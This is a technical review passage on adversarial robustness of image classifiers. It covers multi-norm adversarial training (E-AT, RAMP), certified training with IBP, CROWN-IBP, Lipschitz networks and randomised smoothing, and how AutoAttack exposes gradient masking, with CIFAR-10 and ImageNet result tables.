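Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, changed the network instead of the attack. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel's values and divides by a standard deviation, using running averages of both at test time. They found that these statistics differ between clean images and l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks, so they gave each of the four input types its own normalisation branch.

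During training, each image's type, meaning how it was made, is known, so the image goes through the matching branch. A small network in each layer, called the gate, learns to predict the type. At test time the type is unknown, so the layer computes all four normalised versions and averages them, weighted by the gate's probabilities.

Liu and colleagues report leads of 10 to 20 points over earlier methods, which would be by far the largest improvement in this area. There are two reasons for caution. First, they used AutoAttack only for l_infinity, and its l_1 version, which is much stronger than earlier l_1 attacks, came out a year later. Second, a white-box attacker can target the gate as well as the classifier. The classification loss in training always uses the correct branch, so the network isn't trained to handle images that the gate misjudges. Neither Croce and Hein nor the later RAMP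 paper includes the method in its main comparison.

### Why two norms can be enough

Croce and Hein argue that a trainer can leave out the l_2 attack. Consider a linear classifier with weights w. An attack of radius ε_p can lower its score by at most ε_p times the dual norm of w. It therefore withstands l_1 and l_infinity attacks if the correct class leads by more than both ε_1‖w‖_infinity and ε_infinity‖w‖_1. The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, and ‖w‖_1 × ‖w‖_infinity is at least ‖w‖_2². So the lead also exceeds

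√(ε_1 × ε_infinity) × ‖w‖_2

which is enough to withstand any l_2 attack of radius √(ε_1 × ε_infinity). For the standard CIFAR-10 radii this is √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, and the l_2 radius is only 0.5.

The argument depends on linearity. The largest l_2 ball that fits inside the other two balls has a radius of just 0.22, and the rest of the protection comes from the fact that a linear classifier that is right at two points is also right everywhere between them. Tramèr and Boneh had tested that property with attacks that mix a scaled-down l_infinity perturbation with a scaled-down l_1 one. Mixing can't help against a linear classifier, and it lowered their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. (Mixing l_infinity noise with small rotations did more damage, lowering another model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.)

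Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) runs either an l_1 or an l_infinity attack on each batch, so it takes about as long as single-norm training. During fine-tuning, it picks each norm with probability proportional to the model's recent error under that norm. If the errors are 90% for l_1 and 50% for l_infinity, l_1 gets about 64% of the batches (90/140).

A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch, without any l_2 attacks in training, had 66.4% l_2 accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a model trained only against l_2 attacks. As expected from the geometry, the method fails when the l_2 radius is well above 0.61. At a radius of 1.5, E-AT had 25.5% union accuracy, compared with 35.6% for "max".

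### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

E-AT's more useful result may be that a robust model can change norms quickly. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an l_infinity-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%, almost the same as full training with E-AT. For the strongest network of 2020, a WideResNet-70-16, three epochs raised it from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch took a small vision transformer, XCiT-S, from 2.7% to 26.7% at radii of 4/255, 2 and 255. (This l_1 radius is more than three times the 75 used for AdvXL, so the scores aren't comparable.)

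Fine-tuning can also shift a network's robustness from one norm to another. After three epochs on l_1 attacks, the WideResNet-70-16 had 70.2% l_1 accuracy, about ten points above the previous best, which came from a much smaller network. After three epochs on l_2 attacks, it had 80.0% l_2 accuracy, close to the 81.7% of the same architecture trained on l_2 throughout. But its l_infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9% after the l_1 fine-tuning and to 47.4% after the l_2 fine-tuning.

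### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, try to prevent this forgetting. They saw that a single epoch of l_1 fine-tuning destroys much of an l_infinity model's original robustness. Their method first picks the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which are l_infinity and l_1 at the standard CIFAR-10 radii. It then attacks each image in both norms and minimises

loss on the worse of the two attacked images + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

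Here p is the output for the l_infinity-attacked image and q is the output for the l_1-attacked one. The second term includes only images that the model still classifies correctly under the l_infinity attack. It resembles the stability term in TRADES, except that it compares the outputs for two attacked images instead of a clean image and an attacked one.

When training from scratch, RAMP also tries to recover clean accuracy. In every epoch, it trains two copies of the current network, one on clean images and one on attacked images, and compares how each layer's weights changed. If the two changes point in broadly the same direction, it multiplies the clean change by the cosine of the angle between them. Otherwise, it drops the clean change. It then adds half of what remains of the clean change and half of the adversarial change to the old weights. Training the clean copy adds only 6 seconds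 to a 78-second epoch.

### Accuracy and training time compared

The table shows ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Time is per epoch, relative to training on l_infinity alone. "Random norm" means drawing one of the three norms for each batch.

| Training | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1 |
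| l_2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | |
| l_1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | |
| Random norm | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 1.1 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 3.2 |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 2.0 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 1.1 |
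| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 2.0 |

The RAMP row comes from Jiang and Singh, and the others come from Croce and Hein. RAMP beats "max" by 0.6 points, which is about the standard deviation between runs, so the better reason to use it is that it takes a third less time. "Avg" takes the longest and does no better than drawing a norm at random.

l_infinity is the hardest norm at these radii, and union accuracy follows it closely. The methods with the best union scores stay within about 3 points of the l_infinity specialist but lose 10 to 11 points to the l_1 specialist. E-AT spreads the loss more evenly, at 5.1 points in l_infinity and 6.5 in l_1. Since the l_infinity specialist itself has only 48.1%, better ways of combining norms can't add much to union accuracy on this network without better l_infinity training as well.

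### The highest union scores

The highest union accuracy published at the standard CIFAR-10 radii appears to be 53.3%, which Jiang and Singh reached by fine-tuning the same WideResNet-70-16 with RAMP. The fine-tuned model has a clean accuracy of 90.6%. They measured 51.6% for E-AT on that network. The l_infinity accuracy fell by about 11 points to 54.7%, a much larger drop than on the ResNet-18. The best l_infinity models have improved by more than eight points since 2020, so fine-tuning one of them would probably give a higher union accuracy.

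On ImageNet, at radii of 4/255, 2 and 255, RAMP raised XCiT-S to 29.1%. Jiang and Singh measured 23.4% for E-AT on this network, but Croce and Hein had reported 26.7%, so RAMP's lead may be from 2 to 6 points. RAMP's single epoch took about 23 hours on one GPU, compared with 11 for E-AT.

Newer papers mostly report results in other settings. Jin and colleagues added their S2O penalty to RAMP and report the best union accuracy at two non-standard sets of CIFAR-10 radii, one with a smaller l_infinity ball and the other with a larger l_2 ball. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) builds several expert networks from a low-loss path between trained models and combines them in a way that depends on the input. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18.23%, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE reached 39.65% and multi steepest descent 35.84%.

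### Attacks outside all three balls

Training on several norms also gives some protection against attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 models on eight such attacks, including l_0 attacks, visible patches, artificial fog and snow, and elastic distortion. The model trained only on l_infinity attacks classified 2.0% of images correctly under all eight, and the model trained only on l_1 attacks 8.6%, while "max" and E-AT reached 15.3% and 15.9%. Much of the benefit under l_0 attacks comes from l_1 training, since the l_1 model had 40.9% accuracy under them, E-AT 39.5% and the l_infinity model 7.3%.

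The benefit doesn't extend to corruptions that aren't optimised against the network, such as blur and noise. The model trained only against l_2 attacks scored highest on those, at 79.2%, while the multi-norm models all scored between 71% and 74%. Even against the eight attacks, the best model failed on more than 80% of images.

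## Training for a provable guarantee

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, so a guarantee needs an upper bound. This usually takes the form of a lower bound on the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class. If the margin's lower bound is above zero, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a network's prediction is proven correct in this way. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as *LiST* (2026) sets out.

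A network can be robust to attacks but too hard to verify in practice. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at an l_infinity radius of 8/255. The network had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and exact verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case. Certified training therefore has to produce a network that is both robust and easy to verify.

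### Interval bound propagation, worked through

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with a range and works out the range of every neuron in turn. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns a box with centre c and half-width r into a box with

new centre = Wc + b, new half-width = |W|r

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the two ends of each range.

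Take an image with two pixels, (0.6, 0.4), and a radius of 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons and outputs the margin m:

z_1 = 2x_1 − x_2

z_2 = x_1 − 2x_2

m = ReLU(z_1) − 2 × ReLU(z_2) − 0.4

On the clean image, z_1 is 0.8, z_2 is −0.2 and the margin is 0.4. IBP proceeds as follows.

1. The pixels range from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. Both hidden neurons have a half-width of (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so z_1 ranges from 0.5 to 1.1 and z_2 from −0.5 to 0.1.
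3. After the ReLU, the ranges are 0.5 to 1.1 and 0 to 0.1.
4. The margin is at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so IBP can't certify the image. Yet the network is robust throughout the box, where the lowest margin is 0.1, at (0.5, 0.5). IBP combined the lowest value of the first neuron, at (0.5, 0.5), with the highest value of the second, at (0.7, 0.3), and no single image produces both. At a radius of 0.05, the second neuron stays at zero throughout the box, and IBP gives the exact lowest margin, 0.25.

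Training on the bound means computing the cross-entropy from it instead of from the actual margin. With two classes and margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.51 on the clean image, 0.64 at the true worst point (which FGSM finds here) and 0.74 at the IBP bound. Gradient descent lowers this last value. With more classes, IBP bounds the margin over each wrong class separately.

In a deep network the ranges can grow at every layer until the bound is useless, so trainers start gently. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original recipe, which increases the radius slowly from zero while minimising

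κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × loss at the IBP bound

with κ falling from 1 to 0.

### Why a looser bound can train a better network

According to Melis and colleagues, training on tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training on the looser bounds of IBP. One explanation they cite is that the tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and so harder to minimise. Another is that IBP training changes the network until IBP's own bounds become tight.

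In the small network, for example, lowering the second neuron's bias by 0.1 keeps its output at zero throughout the box, and the IBP bound rises from −0.1 to the exact value of 0.1. But a neuron that is always off can't help classify this image, which is one way IBP training can reduce clean accuracy.

### CROWN-IBP

CROWN, an older verification method, keeps track of the fact that neurons depend on the same pixels. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For z_2 between −0.5 and 0.1, ReLU(z_2) is never above (z_2 + 0.5)/6. Since z_1 is always positive, its ReLU changes nothing. Substituting both into the margin gives

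m ≥ z_1 − (z_2 + 0.5)/3 − 0.4 = (5x_1 − x_2)/3 − 0.567

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 0.1, so CROWN certifies the image that IBP could not.

Calculating such lines for every hidden layer is slow. CROWN-IBP takes the ranges of the hidden neurons from IBP and uses lines only to bound the final output. Its training loss has the same form as IBP's, with the margin bound replaced by

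β × CROWN-IBP bound + (1 − β) × IBP bound

In the original schedule, β falls to zero as the radius grows, so training starts on the tighter bound and ends on the looser one. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best settings on CIFAR-10 and found that a final β near zero was essential at a radius of 8/255, while higher values did better at 2/255.

RobustBench lists a CROWN-IBP model with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 points. The true robust accuracy of the models at the top of the leaderboard is not known this precisely.

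### Mixing attacks with bounds

PGD underestimates the worst loss and IBP overestimates it, so several newer methods aim for something in between. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

α × loss at the IBP bound + (1 − α) × loss at the PGD point

SABR first runs PGD, then applies IBP to a small box of half-width τε around the point PGD found, shifted if necessary to stay inside the original ball. In the example with τ = 0.5, PGD finds (0.5, 0.5), the small box is centred on (0.55, 0.45), and IBP gives the exact margin of 0.1. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so a verifier has to check the finished network on each test image.

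Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the PGD term in MTL-IBP with the divergence between a PGD-trained teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on the attacked image. When they lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply.

The table compares CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. "Retuned" means that Kaulen and colleagues searched for the settings, and blank cells mean no AutoAttack score.

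| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, RobustBench | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 52.47% | | 34.41% |
| IBP, retuned | 50.98% | | 35.35% |
| SABR, retuned | 54.93% | | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.18% | | 35.27% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | | 40.39% |
| PGD only (AD-CERT's teacher) | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of ten images tried |

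Plain IBP, the oldest method here, is within half a point of AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of that size as noise and conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. Only SortNet, an earlier network whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, is clearly ahead.

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the newer methods improve on IBP. Retuned MTL-IBP reaches 64.54% certified accuracy, compared with 55.99% for IBP, and its clean accuracy is ten percentage points higher. SortNet reaches only 56.94% certified accuracy.

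All the retuned scores are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test set. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than Lr. For l_2 distances this gives a certificate from a single forward pass. Moving the list of class scores by a distance s can at most lower the top score by s/√2 and raise the runner-up by s/√2, which reduces the margin by √2 × s. The prediction therefore can't change within

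certified l_2 radius = margin / (√2 × L)

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. For l_infinity, the gap between the scores is divided by 2L, with L measured in that norm.

Every network of linear and ReLU layers has a Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to compute. Under l_2, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. Ten layers that each stretch vectors by up to a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no input gets the full stretch from every layer. Designers therefore usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length.

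Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, sort the ways of doing this by where the constraint enters:

- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.
- A formula can turn unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix, for example W = exp(θ − θᵀ).
- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and make only updates that keep it orthogonal.

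A penalty checked only at random points near the training images is even weaker. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses such a penalty and describes the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified.

Limiting L isn't enough, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii. The loss has to ask for a margin, for instance with

max(0, √2 × L × ε − margin)

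which stops pushing once the image is certified at radius ε.

The constraint also rules out some popular components. Attention, the part of a transformer that exchanges information between patches, multiplies its inputs by one another, so its rate of change has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use neither attention nor convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore mixes information between positions by shifting some features to neighbouring ones, and applies orthogonal matrices between shifts. It is simple enough to train with up to two billion weights.

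### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a certificate for any classifier, whatever its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the answer can't change within an l_2 radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

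where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, winning 90% of the vote gives a radius of 0.32, and winning 99% gives 0.58. The formula follows from another Lipschitz argument. Moving the image by r can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, and the top class keeps its majority as long as this value stays above zero.

The certifier can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p by sampling. In the procedure from *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, it uses 100 copies to choose the class and another 10,000 to compute a lower confidence limit on p, with a 0.1% chance of error. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. Even if all 10,000 copies are assigned to the chosen class, the limit is about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 0.80 for σ = 0.25.

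A larger σ raises the cap on the certified radius but hides more of the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second smoothed model choose σ for each image. The guarantee then holds within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the class. The paper reports relative gains in certified accuracy of 16% to 20% over earlier methods that adapt the noise, on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

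The base classifier must handle noisy images, so trainers usually add noise to its training images. They can instead remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification, a method that Sun and colleagues credit with the best certified accuracy at small radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that at larger radii the diffusion model misestimates the noise and the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on.

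Salman and colleagues added adversarial training to smoothing in 2019. They attack the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. PGD looks for the perturbation δ inside an l_2 ball that maximises

−ln(average over noise of the probability of the correct class at x + δ + noise)

using a few noise samples to estimate the average. The trainer then updates the base network on noisy copies of x + δ. This encourages large majorities throughout the ball, not only at the clean image. A poor attack can make the majorities smaller but can't invalidate the certificate, which depends only on the votes at test time.

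An l_2 certificate also implies an l_infinity certificate, with the radius divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art certified l_infinity accuracy to this conversion. On CIFAR-10, however, certifying an l_infinity radius of 8/255 this way requires an l_2 radius of 1.74, which requires a lot of noise.

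### Recent certified results by norm

The table gives the highest deterministic results from 2025 and 2026 in the papers above. These results hold with certainty, unlike those from smoothing. Scores at different radii or in different norms are not comparable.

| Norm and dataset | Radius | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
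| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| l_infinity, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| l_2, ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| l_2, ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt, trained separately | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.39%, which is 3.3 points above its certified accuracy. The l_2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, is less than a third of the standard attack radius of 0.5.

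For l_1, smoothing with uniform instead of Gaussian noise certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 59.4% at 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% and 82.0%, but it calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linearised version of the network. Unless the approximation error is bounded, those figures are weaker evidence than results from counting the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. Both radii are far below the usual attack radius of 12. None of these results covers l_0 attacks.

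### Why certified accuracy is lower

The best CIFAR-10 models reach about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the highest certified accuracy in the table at that radius is SortNet's 40%. Loose proofs explain little of this difference. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than a percentage point below its AutoAttack accuracy, so a perfect verifier would raise it by less than a point.

Comparing AD-CERT with its teacher is more informative, because both use the same small network. Certified training lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 5.3 points and clean accuracy by 19.9. The teacher reached only 42% under AutoAttack, so much of the gap to 75% probably comes from the larger networks and generated images used to reach the top scores. IBP can't simply use those networks, because its errors grow with depth.

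In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert tested whether the constraint on 1-Lipschitz networks makes them too inflexible to be both accurate and robust. One network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with almost perfect certified accuracy even at an l_2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. They also trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The architecture can fit the training set robustly and it can generalise, but nobody has yet trained it to do both well at once.

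They attribute this to a shortage of data and prove that the shortage can be extreme. In their example, all but one of an input's coordinates are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. An ordinary learner uses the last coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule, and it can only guess the label of any combination missing from the training set. With 50,000 examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

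CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in pixel space along which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of these reduced test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network had only 9% certified accuracy. Much of the information that makes ordinary classification easy is therefore in variations so small that a perturbation can erase them.

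### Whether more data and compute help

When Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation held fixed, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to certified accuracy at l_2 radius 36/255. Longer training on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Adding generated images continued the trend, though the gains shrank when the 1-Lipschitz network stayed the same size.

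Hu and colleagues increased both the size of their network, LipNeXt, and the amount of training data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a drop they attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-weight network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the network's size then raised it to 81.7%. At radius 108/255, the same doubling raised certified accuracy only from 54.9% to 55.8%.

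On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times wider. Depth stopped helping at 64 layers. On the full dataset at radius 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of an earlier 86-million-weight network. The earlier network used generated images, and LipNeXt did not. Data and compute therefore raise certified l_2 accuracy, most clearly at small radii on CIFAR-10. Results for l_infinity at 8/255 show no sign of comparable progress, and plain IBP still performs about as well as its successors there.

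## Testing the trained model

Few of the networks with high accuracy under attack have a robustness certificate, so estimates of their robustness depend on how well they have been attacked. These estimates are too high if the attack is weak or if the network misdirects the attack's search for adversarial examples.

### Signs of gradient masking

FGSM training, adversarial logit pairing and GAIRAT all masked gradients by accident. Other defences build the masking in. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this obfuscated gradients and describe three types, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines roughly as follows:

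- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation, such as rounding, has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence randomises the network or the input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often arise when the defence evaluates a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next evaluation.

Seven of nine uncertified defences at the ICLR 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues developed attacks to get around each type of obfuscated gradient.

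They also described five signs of the problem. Each is something that can't happen if the attack is working properly:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones, although a multi-step attack searches the same ball more thoroughly.
- Black-box attacks, which see only the network's outputs, do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker could run the same black-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
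- A larger radius doesn't lower accuracy, although the larger ball contains the smaller one.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the radius has no limit. At an l_infinity radius of 128/255, an attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right.

A network can be partly robust and partly protected by gradient masking. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high white-box accuracy with only moderate black-box accuracy as a possible sign of this mixture.

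A defence can obfuscate gradients without showing any of the five signs, although researchers have come to treat their absence as proof that a defence is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows this for some defences that add random noise. Similarly, running PGD for 200 steps hardly exposed GAIRAT's gradient masking. The signs are good reasons for suspicion, but a network that shows none of them still needs to be tested with strong attacks.

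### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack combines attacks that tend to fail for different reasons:

| Attack | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps towards any error | A fast general test, and the most effective of the four on randomised defences |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | Finds errors that cross-entropy misses |
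| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Still works on some networks with masked gradients |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries | Needs no gradients at all |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

Ordinary PGD requires someone to choose a step size, and the result depends heavily on the choice. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a large number of steps is no proof of a strong attack. Large steps are good for exploring the ball and small ones for climbing the last part of a peak. Auto-PGD moves from one to the other according to its progress:

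1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball.
2. Check progress at fixed points. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the previous check left it alone and the best loss hasn't improved since.
4. After halving, return to the point with the highest loss so far.

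Auto-PGD leaves the tester only the number of steps to choose, so there is little room to pick settings that make a defence look stronger than it is. With cross-entropy as the loss, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which a constant step of 2ε worked best.

Cross-entropy causes trouble of its own. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, which makes the probability of "cat" 0.87. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any decision, but the computer now rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. PGD then has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

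DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, with or without the factor of 100. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. The targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with the target class's logit and slightly changes the denominator.

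One published network had 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing its logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

No single attack in the set is safe to use alone, because each left accuracy higher than the best of the four did on at least one model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for the targeted version of Auto-PGD.

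### The 2020 re-evaluation

Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein re-tested with AutoAttack, eight lost more than 30 points of their published robust accuracy. Only one model's score didn't fall, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its published result, which was obtained using 200-step PGD with 180 restarts. AutoAttack also lowered all nine scores that Croce and Hein checked for randomised defences, seven by more than ten points.

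Some of the broken defences had seemed much better than PGD training. These are CIFAR-10 models at 8/255:

| Training method | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
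| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

The first four methods all had published scores at least ten points above that of PGD training, but all ended up at least seven points below it. More worryingly, cross-entropy PGD gave scores close to the published ones even with automatic step sizes, so a careful researcher who relied on it would have ranked these four methods above PGD training. On the PGD-trained model, by contrast, the attacks that use gradients all give nearly the same score.

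### Survey scores beside AutoAttack scores

The survey by Bai and colleagues copies each method's robust accuracy from the paper that introduced it, so it shows what researchers believed before they had a common test. The next table compares some of the survey's CIFAR-10 scores with those on RobustBench, both at an l_infinity radius of 8/255.

| Method | Attack in the survey | Survey | RobustBench | Drop, in points | Network on RobustBench |
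|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 63.10% | 59.53% | 3.57 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* | FGSM | 62.18% | 56.03% | 6.15 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| Hypersphere embedding | PGD, 500 steps | 60.75% | 53.74% | 7.01 | WideResNet-34-20 |
| YOPO | PGD, 20 steps | 47.98% | 44.83% | 3.15 | WideResNet-34-10 |
| MMA | PGD, 100 steps | 47.18% | 41.44% | 5.74 | WideResNet-28-4 |
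| Free | PGD, 100 steps | 46.19% | 41.47% | 4.72 | WideResNet-34-10 |

(Hypersphere embedding rescales the features and the last layer's weights so that only the angles between them matter.)

The comparison is most direct for YOPO, MMA and Free, because the survey's figures are the same published scores that Croce and Hein compared with their results. Carmon and colleagues had already lowered their figure to 62.5% with their strongest attack, so AutoAttack accounts for about three points of that drop. For hypersphere embedding, the survey specifies only a wide residual network, so the leaderboard model may be a different size, which could explain part of the seven-point drop.

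The networks in the last column also differ from row to row, so the table is better for comparing attacks than for ranking training methods. The results for MMA and Free show how much the attack matters. MMA leads Free by a point in the survey, but the two are level under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced Free's accuracy to 43.66% but left MMA's at 50.12%, which is higher than its published score. Only the targeted search brought MMA down, to 41.74%.

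The survey gives TRADES a robust accuracy of 84.03%, while RobustBench lists 53.08%. The radius is again the same in both, 0.031 (about 7.9/255), but the survey's figure comes from a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack. RobustBench's TRADES model classifies 84.92% of clean images correctly, so if the survey's figure is for the same model, the attack fooled it on fewer than one image in a hundred. The survey gives neither β nor clean accuracy, so its figure may be for a version with a different β.

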